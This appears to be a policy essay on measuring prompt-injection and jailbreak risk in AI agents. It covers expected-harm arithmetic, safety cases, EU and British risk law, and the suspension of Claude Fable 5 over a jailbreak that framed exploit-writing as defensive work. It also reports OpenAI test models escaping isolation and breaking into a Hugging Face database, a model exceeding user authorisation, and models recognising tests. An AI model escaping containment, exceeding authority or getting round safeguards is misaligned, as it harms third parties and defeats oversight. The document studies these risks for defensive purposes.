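A developer can also pass by adding weak attacks to the test. If 10 of 100 attacks succeed, adding 900 crude ones that always fail lowers the rate from 10% to 1%. Counting attacks that the agent never encountered has a similar effect, so Anthropic's practice of excluding them is more honest. Another option is to repeat the test and report the best result. An agent with a true attack success rate of 1.2% has about a 35% chance of scoring 1% or less in one test of 1,000 independent attempts, but about a 72% chance of doing so at least once in three tests.

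A published threshold should therefore specify the test as well as the number. At a minimum, the developer should say in advance who will attack the agent, how many attempts they will get, which attempts count and how many times the test will run. The attackers should attack the actual product, and the developer shouldn't see their attacks beforehand.

It also helps to run an older agent through the same test, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.5. If the old agent also resists nearly every attack, the attacks are probably too weak for the new one's score to mean much. But even if attacks often succeed against the old agent, the test may not have been hard for the new one, because the attacks may have been tailored to the old model.

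## How can a developer show that the remaining risk is acceptable?

To show that the remaining risk is acceptable, a developer has to estimate how much harm the agent will do once people use it, and give others good reasons to believe the estimate. This is necessary even if the agent has passed a test by meeting a release criterion.

### From a success rate to expected harm

An email assistant does harm when it reads an item carrying a serious attack, the attack hijacks the model, and the hijacked model gets past the remaining controls. The expected number of harmful events in a year is therefore

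items read × share carrying a serious attack × share of those attacks that hijack the agent × share of hijacks that pass the remaining controls

In an example with invented numbers, an assistant's users together receive one billion items a year, and one in a million carries a serious attack, for a total of 1,000 attacks. If 0.5% of those attacks hijack the agent, there are five hijacks a year. If 10% of the hijacks get past the remaining controls, the developer should expect an average of one harmful event every two years.

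If attackers become a hundred times as active, the expected number rises to 50 a year, or about one a week. The assistant hasn't changed, and it would score the same on every test. Changing any of the other shares also matters a lot:

| What changes | Expected harmful events a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| Attacks become 100 times as common | 50 |
| The remaining controls miss half of all hijacks, not a tenth | 2.5 |
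| 2.3% of attacks hijack the agent | 2.3 |
| 91% of attacks hijack the agent | 91 |

The 2.3% is the upper bound from the browser test in which no attack succeeded, so a test of that size can't rule out 2.3 harmful events a year even when every attack fails. The 91% comes from the coding test with Gray Swan's strongest attacker and isn't a forecast for email.

The developer can count the items from its own records. It can also measure the share of attacks that get past the remaining controls, as long as it tests with attacks that have already hijacked the model, because the controls may miss the same attacks the model does. The share of items that carry a serious attack is much harder to measure, because the developer can count only the attacks it notices.

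Researchers have started looking for injections on the open web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that site owners and contributors, as well as attackers, can embed instructions in a page. Counting all embedded instructions would therefore overstate the number of serious attacks.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google scanned several versions of a public web archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. If the number kept growing by 32% every three months, it would rise a hundredfold in about four years.

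But the number of attacks may not grow steadily, because criminals do more of whatever pays. In the example, 1,000 malicious emails a year lead to half a theft on average. If a stolen mailbox is worth $500, the attackers together would earn about $250, too little to pay for developing the attack. Ten million malicious emails would earn them $2.5 million. The share of malicious items could therefore stay tiny for years and then jump once somebody has an attack that works.

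The developer's own decisions also affect this share. Attacks become less profitable when safeguards improve and more profitable when the agent has access to more valuable data. A developer that gives its agent new permissions shouldn't assume that attacks will stay as rare as before.

Google's published method for estimating the risk from prompt injection measures only the third of the four factors, the share of attacks that hijack the agent. Two of Google's three automated attackers can see how likely the assistant is to comply, which an outsider normally can't, so the measured rate is probably higher than outsiders of similar skill would achieve. The method doesn't estimate how many malicious emails people receive or how much a leak would harm them. For attacks that the model doesn't resist, Google relies on monitoring and ordinary security engineering, which the test doesn't measure.

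### When the average is a poor guide

Whether half an event a year is tolerable depends on how much damage an event could do. If each event is the loss of one mailbox and costs $5,000, the expected cost is about $2,500 a year. An additional one in 10,000 chance each year that an attack spreads through every customer's mailbox and does $10 billion of damage would add $1 million to the expected annual cost.

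Nearly all of the expected cost now comes from an event that will probably never happen and whose probability nobody can measure. The expected cost is $10 million if the true chance is one in 1,000, but only $100,000 if the chance is one in 100,000. A developer that earns $5 million a year from the assistant can't tell from these figures whether the product is worth the risk.

The average also doesn't show whether customers would be compensated. The developer could pay for ordinary losses out of revenue, but the rare event would bankrupt it and leave most of its customers with nothing. A developer should therefore estimate the risk of such an event separately, and try to make it impossible by limiting the agent's permissions before relying on it being unlikely.

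### Safety cases

An estimate like this is only as reliable as the reasons for each number in it. Companies in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries set out such reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition of a safety case from a British defence standard, which requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid".

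The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it can't cause the harm in question. That argument won't work for an email assistant that can read private messages and send them to anyone. Its developer has to argue that the safeguards are good enough, which is harder because attackers will look for ways around them.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote an argument of this kind for a hypothetical chat assistant. Several of them work for the UK AI Security Institute. The danger they consider is that a novice, someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, uses a jailbreak to get help with causing large-scale harm. The developer's main claim is that, with the safeguards on, the assistant doesn't raise the expected harm above some threshold *T*. These are the claims that support it, slightly simplified:

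| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| The assistant could push this risk above *T* only by helping novices along one particular route to harm | Experts' assessment of what the model can do |
| Tests don't make the safeguards look stronger than they are | Skilled testers, paid well for success, with at least the resources a novice would have |
| The estimate of risk based on those tests errs on the high side | Experts' assessment |
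| If the safeguards suddenly failed, the risk would stay below *T* for at least a month | Simulations |
| The developer will act within a month of seeing the risk heading for *T* | Policies that it adopts in advance |
| The safeguards will stay in place | The same policies, and the lack of any outsider likely to be able and willing to remove them |

The testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each answer takes them. When the developer would have banned a tester's account, it tells the tester and adds the time a novice would need to get a new account. It leaves the account open because a real ban would slow the search for jailbreaks.

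The developer then turns these times into an estimate of harm. If novices make *a* attempts a year and each success does damage *D*, the expected annual damage is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t* on an attempt, and *f*(*t*) describes how long novices are willing to keep going. The integral is the chance that an average attempt succeeds. Safeguards reduce it by making every stage take longer. If a novice needs *r* answers, gets *Q* of them per day from an unprotected assistant, and would need an extra *E*(*r*) days to get past the safeguards, then

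p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

In other words, the novice reaches the same chance of success *E*(*r*) days later, by which time many others will have given up.

Suppose that ten novices a year make an attempt, and that an unprotected assistant gives them a 5% chance of success after 60 days' work and no chance before that. If half of them would persist for 60 days, the expected number of successes is 0.25 a year. If the safeguards add 120 days and only one novice in ten would persist for 180, it falls to 0.05. The developer also subtracts the successes that would happen without any AI. If that number is 0.02, the protected assistant is responsible for 0.03 successes a year. (These numbers are invented too.)

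Clymer and colleagues also simulated what would happen if somebody published a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to rise above the threshold, because novices need time to carry out an attack. A developer that responds within a month, by repairing the safeguards or restricting access, would therefore act in time.

This simulation assumes that publishing the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try it, which seems optimistic. An easy method would probably attract people who wouldn't otherwise try, just as a profitable injection attracts more attackers. If the number of attempts rose tenfold, the developer might have much less than three months.

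The argument also depends heavily on expert judgement. Experts decide whether the requests are representative, how many people will attempt attacks and how much damage a successful attack would do. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally better than having no model. They also warn that a developer who makes every assumption pessimistic may end up "crying wolf". The format lets a critic see which judgement a conclusion depends on and dispute that judgement.

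A developer writing the same safety case now would also need new evidence that the model behaves the same way in tests as it will after release. In 2025, the paper could partly support this claim by arguing that models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. By September 2026, OpenAI was advising developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

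The one-month grace period is the hardest part to apply to prompt injection. Clymer and colleagues say that their approach doesn't suit harms that need only a few requests, and they leave fast-moving threats for future work. A hijacked email assistant can send a passport scan in seconds, and Microsoft needed five months to fix EchoLeak.

A safety case for the assistant would have to show that the harm stays tolerable even while a working attack is in circulation. Limits on the assistant's permissions make that easier to argue, because an engineer can check them directly and the developer needs far fewer estimates.

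### OpenAI's reviews before each wider release

OpenAI has started to use safety cases itself. The change followed an incident in July 2026, when models it was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes three stages in which more people gradually get access to a model:

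| Stage | Who uses the model | Protections that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | OpenAI's employees, for practical work | Increasingly, the model's own behaviour and controls on the system around it |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside OpenAI | The same, with access wider still |

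A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The reviewers decide whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may examine their conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may provide oversight.

Reviewing a model before employees use it is clearly better than waiting until public release, since the Hugging Face incident happened before any release. The reviewers also judge the model together with what it can access, which matters for prompt injection because the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another.

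In September, OpenAI also decided not to release a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised or communicate well about the work it had done. Jain described a trade-off between these problems and laziness, on which the model had improved. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's bar can stop a release, but a customer can't tell from it how high the bar is for prompt injection.

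Whether protection is "sufficient" is a matter of judgement. In September, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. That statement came with guidelines for one type of training, so it doesn't show how strict the later reviews are. But it is a good reason to ask for the evidence in a safety case, because the label alone guarantees little.

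Outsiders will check some of that evidence. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that assess AI systems: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought they were good choices but complained that the evaluators' access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

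Apollo Research can publish its findings. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. The first assessments cover training and internal use, so customers can't use them to judge whether a released email agent is safe enough.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets a test for residual risk, but only for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit checks and critical infrastructure. That probably includes an agent that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, but probably not an ordinary email assistant.

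The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and to add controls for risks it can't eliminate. It then requires that the remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who judges this, but in practice the provider will do so first, since it has to set up the risk management system.

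Article 9 doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, but it requires providers to test before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have already defined. So the maker of a recruitment agent will have to choose a threshold before testing, which Anthropic and OpenAI didn't publicly do for their browser agents.

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and to resist outsiders who try to exploit its weaknesses to change how it behaves. That description fits prompt injection well. Article 15 doesn't set a maximum attack success rate either.

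Neither article applies yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. A system on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms the dates and notes that the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

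Those rules cover the companies that build the most advanced models. The EU published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to help them comply, and the Georgetown research centre CSET describes it as voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on severe risks. A company that signs up has to:

1. Define in advance how it will decide whether each risk is acceptable, normally with measurable levels of model capability.
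2. Explain why those criteria are good enough.
3. Add a safety margin, for example in case attackers get round the safeguards.
4. Go ahead with the model only if the risks are acceptable by those criteria.

Before release, the company also sends the EU's AI Office a detailed justification and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The requirement to describe these conditions would be very useful for prompt injection. The email assistant's developer could write that its estimate of 0.5 harmful events a year holds only while fewer than one item in 500,000 carries a serious attack. If attacks became more common than that, it would be clear that the justification no longer held.

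The Code leaves the acceptable level of risk to the company. It lets a company express a risk as a probability and an amount of damage, but its example, "X-Y%" by "X-Y EUR damage", has placeholders instead of numbers. The AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 computing operations in training to decide which models face the stricter rules, but this measures the amount of computation used in training, not how much harm is acceptable.

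The Code is also about models and systemic risks, meaning very large-scale dangers. A universal jailbreak that helped people build weapons would clearly be relevant, but the theft of one user's mailbox would not, even though thousands of such thefts might do more harm than many of the events the developer has to analyse.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law instead requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *ALARP "at a glance"*, by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, traces the meaning to a 1949 court case about a coal mine. An employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble involved is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

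HSE says that spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. It says there is no simple formula for cases between these extremes.

No rule applies this principle specifically to AI agents, but a developer could still use it. Suppose asking the user to confirm every first-time recipient would cut the email assistant's harmful events from 0.5 to 0.1 a year, and would cost $200,000 a year in development and lost customers. If each event does $1 million of harm, the measure prevents $400,000 of harm a year, which is twice its cost, so it is clearly worth adopting.

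If each event does $250,000 of harm, the measure prevents only $100,000 of harm, half of what it costs. It would fail an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Under the British principle, the developer would have to adopt it unless a cost of twice the benefit counts as grossly disproportionate. In its guidance on that term, HSE says that the ratio can be higher when the risk is greater, and that the courts haven't settled which factors count.

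This is a sensible way to decide whether to add one more safeguard. It wouldn't require every possible layer of defence, and HSE explicitly rejects that reading. One cautious company also wouldn't automatically set the standard for the others. Where an industry has established good practice, HSE expects employers to follow it. With a new technology, it expects them to follow whatever good practice exists and then work out whether they can reasonably do more. AI agents fall into this second group, since developers still disagree about basic questions such as whether users should approve each action.

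The principle alone can't settle whether to release an agent, because a developer might adopt every affordable safeguard and still have a dangerous product. British regulators therefore divide risks into three bands. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* applies these bands to sites that handle dangerous chemicals. Risks in the top band are unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce them. Those in the middle band are tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable, and those in the bottom band are broadly acceptable.

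HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* suggests an upper limit on the risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, and treats 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. These figures are guidelines, not legal limits, and no regulator has published an equivalent for stolen mailboxes or fraudulent payments.

European law is worded more strictly. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible", while the British court said that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". Taken literally, Article 9 could require a safeguard that costs a thousand times what it saves. However, it covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce through design or information, which leaves room to consider cost.

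Lawyers have argued about this for years. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the European Commission's original approach unworkable and supported amendments that would take reasonableness and cost into account. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes using the British principle to interpret "acceptable residual risk". If courts agree, the developer of a recruitment agent will need to report how many attacks succeeded and also explain which safeguards it rejected and why.

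### Who may accept the risk

All of these tests leave much of the decision to the company that wants to release the agent. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for the most capable models, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI is revising the framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

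It makes sense for the company to decide first, because it knows the most about the agent. But the company receives the profits, while most of the harm from a leaked mailbox falls on other people. A release can therefore look worthwhile to the company even if it does everyone else more harm than good.

The user can accept some of the risk herself. If she knows roughly how likely a leak is, and can decline to use the assistant without losing much, it seems reasonable to let her decide about her own tax returns. In practice she rarely knows the likelihood, and she can't tell from a warning that attacks are possible whether her chance of losing her mailbox this year is one in ten or one in ten million. She may also have little choice if her employer has installed the assistant on her work computer.

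She also can't consent for the people who write to her. If her mailbox contains private messages from 300 people, a leak exposes them as well as her, though only she agreed to use the assistant. The pensioners who receive fraudulent messages after a jailbreak didn't consent either. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the Hugging Face incident to an aeroplane on a test flight falling on people "who weren't even passengers".

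A developer can't get consent from everyone who might one day email a customer. This alone doesn't make the risk unacceptable, because people impose small risks on strangers all the time. Drivers, for example, endanger pedestrians without their consent. But governments set speed limits, and most require drivers to carry insurance that pays the people they injure. AI developers mostly set their own limits on risk, and compensation can't make leaked messages private again.

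British regulators give more protection to people who haven't chosen a risk. The Health and Safety Executive's suggested upper limit on risk is ten times stricter for the public than for workers, who at least know about the danger and are paid for the job. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* also advises officials to find out what the public is worried about and why, as well as doing the technical analysis.

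The EU's Code of Practice is weaker on this point. It requires a company to say whether and how governments or other outsiders influence its decision to go ahead, so a company could apparently comply by saying that they don't.

Who should get to accept the remaining risk probably depends on who could be hurt and how badly. A well-informed user can accept the risk that her own assistant will get a summary wrong or misfile an email. A developer can accept the risk of losses that it is able and willing to repay in full. When an attack could do severe or permanent harm to people who never chose the product, someone who doesn't profit from the release should set the limit on acceptable risk, but for most AI agents nobody has yet been given that job.

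## Should a product be withdrawn when an attack is found after release?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US government order led the company to switch it off for everyone for 18 days, because researchers had found a way past some of its safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that the US had never before used export controls to stop a commercial AI model that the public was already using.

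### The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the public, with safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

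Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak that wasn't universal. They presented the task as routine defensive work and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon called officials on the night of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies contacted the administration that evening or the next morning.

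Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to do so, citing a national security threat without giving details. The order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026) had a script querying Fable 5 about once a minute, and it lost access at 9:59 p.m.

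Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again in late June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

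### The case for the order and the case against it

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak. Nolan reports Sacks's account that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the government would never have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

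There is a reasonable argument for suspending Fable 5 over a hole in its safeguards, since a government can reverse a suspension but not an attack on a power grid. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model, and only its safeguards keep those abilities from the public. When someone finds a hole in them, nobody can be sure right away how big it is.

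Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave no access to the abilities that make Mythos special. When it tested other models on the same material, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5. The company argued that developers could release almost nothing if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model. This seems right for current models, since no developer has shown that its safeguards stop every narrow jailbreak.

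The two accounts of that Friday don't quite match. Sacks says Anthropic could have kept the model available by fixing it, while the company's source describes a demand to take it down within 90 minutes. Both may be true if they describe different calls. Refusing even to start on a repair would be hard to defend, because Anthropic had one ready in under three weeks. But if the company had 90 minutes and no details, it had no real chance to fix the model.

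Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the Amazon report because Anthropic sent it to her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says the researchers had asked for the kind of help defenders need every day, and that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence. Anthropic's new classifier suggests she was half right, because it blocked the technique but also led to more refusals for programmers doing harmless work.

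Other security experts objected. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* reports that an open letter sent two days after the order had 54 signatories. The letter asked the government to lift the controls and to assess AI risks openly in future. SC Media quotes the letter's claim that models of this class are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

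Anthropic's argument is different. If the letter is right, the order would have achieved little even against a universal jailbreak, because attackers had other models that were nearly as good. But if Mythos 5 is exceptional, as Anthropic says, the value of the order depends on how much of the model's ability attackers could use through the jailbreak.

The public evidence on that question is thin. The government has published neither the order nor its reasons, and Amazon hasn't published its report. Even members of Congress had to rely on "publicly available accounts" when they wrote to the Commerce Department on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Most of the technical record therefore comes from Anthropic, and Moussouris is the main independent check on it. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic isn't paying her (quoted in Willison,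 2026), but it did choose her as a reader. She also says her colleagues who signed the letter hadn't read the report.

Her description of the report reveals a gap in Anthropic's defence. Amazon's researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code with flaws they had planted themselves. A weaker model can often find such flaws, so the test could hardly have revealed an ability unique to Fable 5. Anthropic's comparison with other models shows that this demonstration was harmless, but not what the same technique would have produced on harder code. The company's post doesn't describe trying that.

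Some other evidence favours Anthropic. CAISI, part of the same department that imposed the controls, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, though this account also comes from Anthropic. In September the company reported on the most notable misuse it had found between December 2025 and August 2026. WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reports that only one case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, which was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. Anthropic's report covers selected cases that the company detected, so it can't rule out others.

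Nolan also repeats a Semafor report that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. That would greatly strengthen the case for acting the same day. But Semafor couldn't establish what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised it with the company.

### Minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks

Whether the jailbreak was serious depends on what Fable 5's safeguards are meant to stop. Anthropic published a list in July that sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

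| Group | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging | Allow, with some false alarms |

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless or nearly harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably fine in order to miss fewer harmful ones. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

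A minor jailbreak allows requests that the safety margin should have blocked, but not clearly harmful ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours, so an attacker can use it at every stage of an attack without looking for a new jailbreak each time.

The research group FAR.AI measures the last of these by counting a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as cybersecurity or biological weapons. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes 1,500 attacks on each of four models, assembled from publicly documented techniques. The attacks included 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278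 for Gemini. For the other two models, FAR.AI had spent the equivalent of $14,200 without finding one.

In July the public could use two models with hundreds of known universal jailbreaks, a few weeks after the government had stopped a model over a narrow jailbreak. One official explained this apparent inconsistency to Axios by saying that other models don't threaten national security because they are less capable than Mythos. A narrow jailbreak of a very capable model can matter more than a universal jailbreak of a weaker one.

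Anthropic classes every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor, but that label is debatable for Amazon's. The model wrote code that exploited a vulnerability, and exploit development is on Anthropic's list of things to block. Moussouris describes the same output as scripts for testing whether a repair had worked. The code could serve either purpose, and Anthropic's definition of "minor" is broad enough to include some behaviour that the company calls ambiguous.

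The breadth of a jailbreak is also a poor measure of how much harm it can do. A narrow jailbreak that reveals one unknown flaw in software that every bank uses could do more damage than a universal jailbreak of a model with little knowledge.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Software companies have long used a common score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, to decide which flaws to fix first. The AI industry had not agreed on an equivalent for jailbreaks by June, so Anthropic and the government had no shared way to argue about how bad this one was. In July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level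 depends on four scores:

| Score | Low if | High if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
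| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level. People can then raise the level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has no quick fix, or if the model has revealed a critical, previously unknown flaw in common software. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

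One of Anthropic's examples uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large because an attacker couldn't have got the same help elsewhere. The technique might score nothing for breadth if it worked only on this flaw, but assessors could still raise the level because so many companies used the software.

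Suppose someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw in the same way. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. The assessor doesn't go on to the other scores, even if the jailbreak is public and works on the first try.

The Amazon jailbreak would also get CJS-0, if one accepts Anthropic's finding that much weaker models could do everything in the report. Officials who thought the same technique might work on harder code would score it higher. The scale wouldn't have settled the argument in June, but it would have narrowed it to whether the technique works on harder code, which testers could check in a few days.

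### Who sets the baseline

The capability score compares a jailbreak with the other tools attackers could use instead. Under the draft, a developer scoring reports about its own model would decide which tools to count, and it has an obvious interest in finding that they are just as good as the jailbreak. The rule against lowering a level doesn't help if the first score is already too low.

The comparison also makes each developer's standard depend on its least careful competitor. If an attacker can jailbreak Grok for $58, a jailbroken Grok is arguably an existing tool, and a jailbreak of another company's model scores zero unless it gives attackers more than Grok does. Each company could truthfully say that its own flaw adds nothing, even though attackers could choose among several vulnerable models.

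0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* describes a rival scoring system that takes the opposite approach to Anthropic's, giving a technique a higher score if it works on more companies' models. Anthropic's system measures how much one company would achieve by fixing its model, while 0DIN's measures how much trouble the technique could cause altogether. A company deciding whether to withdraw a product needs Anthropic's measure, but a regulator should care about both, because it can tell every company to fix the flaw.

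The draft also gives little weight to jailbreaks that help novices. Its top capability score is for jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or speed up experts. That makes sense for the most sophisticated attacks, but thousands of unskilled criminals could also do a lot of damage if each became a little more capable.

Discoverability can change within hours. The score ranges from zero for a technique that a trusted researcher keeps secret to the maximum for one that is public. The Amazon technique went from secret to public in a few days, largely because people in the dispute about it explained to journalists and readers why they thought it harmless. An assessor should therefore ask what a jailbreak would score if it leaked tomorrow, especially if the repair will take weeks.

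Anthropic immediately used the draft in a new programme on HackerOne, a site where companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) explains that Anthropic assesses the reports using the scale's four measures.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, published a successor, version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. It has the same four components under slightly different names, and scores each from 0 to 3. Some definitions are more precise. For example, a jailbreak gets the top score for scope only if it works in at least two unrelated categories of attack without redesign.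 The Forum also says that a zero means ordinary security procedures should deal with the jailbreak, not that it is harmless.

The Frontier Model Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. The framework keeps the moving baseline, so the companies that make the models still write the standard for judging them. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* made a similar complaint about Anthropic in the summer, though it agreed that the Amazon jailbreak was minor at most. The Forum seems aware of the problem. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question and said that deciding which risks are acceptable requires public discussion.

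### When to withdraw

Neither scale specifies when a company should withdraw a model. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are using to cripple a banking system, Anthropic promises to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It doesn't say whether those would include switching the model off.

Withdrawing a product does more harm than delaying it, because people already depend on it. The law firm Steptoe warned that a team that had standardised on one model could lose it without notice and for an unknown time. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. The order also took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to find and repair flaws before criminals could exploit them.

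A company can weigh those costs against the risk, at least roughly. Suppose that a day without the model costs its users *B*, that the jailbreak has a probability *q* of being broad enough for serious attacks, and that if it is, leaving the model on causes an expected harm of *H* a day. Switching it off is worthwhile while

q × H > B

If *B* is $20 million and *H* is $1 billion (both numbers are invented), the company should switch the model off when *q* is above 2%. On the first evening, when the company has a report from a credible source and has had no time to test it, 5% might be a fair estimate of *q*, which would justify a suspension. If two days of testing bring the estimate down to 1%, the company should turn the model back on.

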